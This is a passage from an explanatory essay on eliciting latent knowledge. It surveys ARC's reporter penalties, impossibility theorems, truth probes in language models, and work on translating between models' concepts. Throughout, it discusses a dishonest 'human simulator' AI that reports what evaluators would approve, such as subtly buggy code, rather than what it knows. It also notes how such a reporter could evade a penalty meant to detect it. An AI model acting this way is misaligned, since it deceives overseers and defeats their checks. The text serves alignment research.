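They consider a penalty for computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. It might fail if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person's reasoning about them takes little computation. Participants in a contest that ARC ran later suggested other penalties. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator uses only the video. A dishonest reporter could get around this by using the internal state to choose randomly among situations that fit the video.

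Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved two theorems about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's beliefs. One theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes a learner can predict. If Mara wrongly labels vinegar as water in 1 of 100 training examples, always in circumstances the learner can recognise, a human simulator matches all her labels, while an honest reporter matches only 99%. Every AI that does as well as possible in this training will therefore be a simulator.

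The other theorem applies even when every label is correct. If the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training, a training method that has no preference among equally capable AIs may produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the AI may have learned to recognise either correct code or code the engineer would approve. The two differ when somebody submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

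The impossibility result has limits. Real training methods prefer some networks to others that perform equally well, and the theorem does not establish which way that preference goes. Designers can also examine an AI's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. In another respect the result is optimistic, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. An AI that knows only atoms would face this problem when Mara asks about her grandmother's ghost.

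Recent work gives some evidence that language models represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained on plain statements ranked a new true statement above a new false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. Another probe distinguished falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, and it relied on an almost completely different direction in the model's activity. However, the truth probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than what the model believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested only colours, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It traces the difference between the believed and real colours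 to how the model routes information into a shared slot for the answer.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good each evaluator is, from poor to excellent, and then asking it to answer for an ideal one. If the model has learned how answers change as evaluators improve, its answers should move toward what it knows. But training included no ideal evaluator, so "what an ideal evaluator would say" could still come to mean what a very careful human would say.

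### How far can a concept stretch?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* responds to ARC's report by examining what would follow if someone solved the problem. It describes a hypothetical tool that learns from easy cases, which people can label perfectly, and has two guarantees: it never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and it outputs yes for at least one case outside the easy ones. Anyone could then add that case to the training data and run the tool again. If the tool always found another case, a few simple examples would eventually be enough to answer every question, however strange.

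The essay argues that this is absurd, because stretching a concept to unfamiliar cases often requires knowing what people value. In one example, a robotic surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog is healthy by every ordinary test, but it starves because living things are built from molecules of a particular handedness, and no food on Earth can nourish a mirror-image dog. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating the dog would do no harm. The tool could not learn from the easy cases that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds, so either the tool cannot exist or it got information about our values from nowhere.

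Some readers objected that rerunning the tool on its own conclusions can't add information, since a perfect reasoner would have drawn those conclusions from the original examples. The author agreed, but replied that nobody knows how much information the original examples contain, and that the reruns might just be steps in working it out. Another reader pointed out that repeated improvement can go on forever without covering everything. For example, a program that classifies essays could learn to ignore one extra blank space at the end, then two, then three, and never learn anything else.

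The same reader suggested a more direct argument. Two possible meanings of a question can agree on every easy case but disagree on a harder one. A tool that must never answer yes wrongly has to answer no to the harder case, so it can't learn everything. The author objected that this would also prove that no program can learn to tell cats from dogs. I'm inclined to side with the reader, because the problem comes from requiring a guarantee against mistakes, and programs that recognise cats have no such guarantee.

 

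Two other replies do more to limit the damage. One is that a learner should become less confident as cases get further from its examples. This removes the paradox, and the author accepted it. The other is that the tool could return "ambiguous". An AI with the goal of bringing Mara water can then look for a plan in which the answer is clearly yes, without deciding whether heavy water counts. The dog example shows where this might fail, since the learner has to notice when a healthy-looking result is unlike its examples. That seems manageable for a glass of water, but it would be much harder for an AI with a goal that changes the whole world.

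### Translating between models that already exist

Experiments since 2025 have tested how much of a translation between two models can be worked out from their internal structure alone. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Different models assign incompatible lists to the same text. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to convert one model's lists into another's without showing it any text in both forms. The translator had to produce lists that looked like the other model's, preserve the distances between texts, and recover the original list when translating back. Like de Blanc's method, theirs relies only on structure.

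Across 20 pairings of models, the closest of 8,192 candidates to a translated text was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time. The translators were trained on search queries and Wikipedia answers, and some did much worse on hospital records. One translator's accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, and another's from 99% to 60%. A translator that works on everyday subjects can therefore fail on specialised ones, which is a concern if Mara's wants depend on unusual details.

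Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did something similar with brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each pair of people, they learned a translation from photographs that only one of the two had seen, then tested it on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. The right photograph ranked 2.7th on average, compared with 258th by chance, and ranked first 78% of the time. This makes it more plausible that someone could translate between a person's concepts and a machine's, but these translations were all between human brains, and recognising a photograph is very different from recognising a want.

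Researchers still disagree about how much models have in common overall. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the apparent agreement between models disappeared when they corrected for model size. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can make agreement disappear, because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so whether models agree more widely is still unknown. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge on relations between items more than on exact distances.

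Agreement between models wouldn't settle what their shared concepts refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If both water and vinegar set off the same internal signal, the signal might mean "water" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "water or vinegar" and be correct both times. Finding the same signal in a second model wouldn't show which meaning is right. To work out what a signal means, the paper suggests looking at how the system uses it in its tasks.

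People can also supply some of the meaning of a model's internal features. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) starts with a model whose features already have plain-language descriptions and maps a new model's features onto that model's, so the new model doesn't have to be labelled from scratch. A feature with no counterpart in the first model would still need a label.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a translation sound if whatever fits the original term also fits the translated one. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") is not. The result depends on which objects someone checks. If they check only water and milk, "clear liquid" is a sound translation of "water", and the test doesn't reveal that vinegar is also a clear liquid.

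*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) considers two people, each unaware of some things the other knows about. It proves that their languages can be translated into each other consistently if and only if both are incomplete descriptions of one larger set of possibilities. For Mara and the AI, that set would have to include both her grandmother's ghost and the atoms in the glass.
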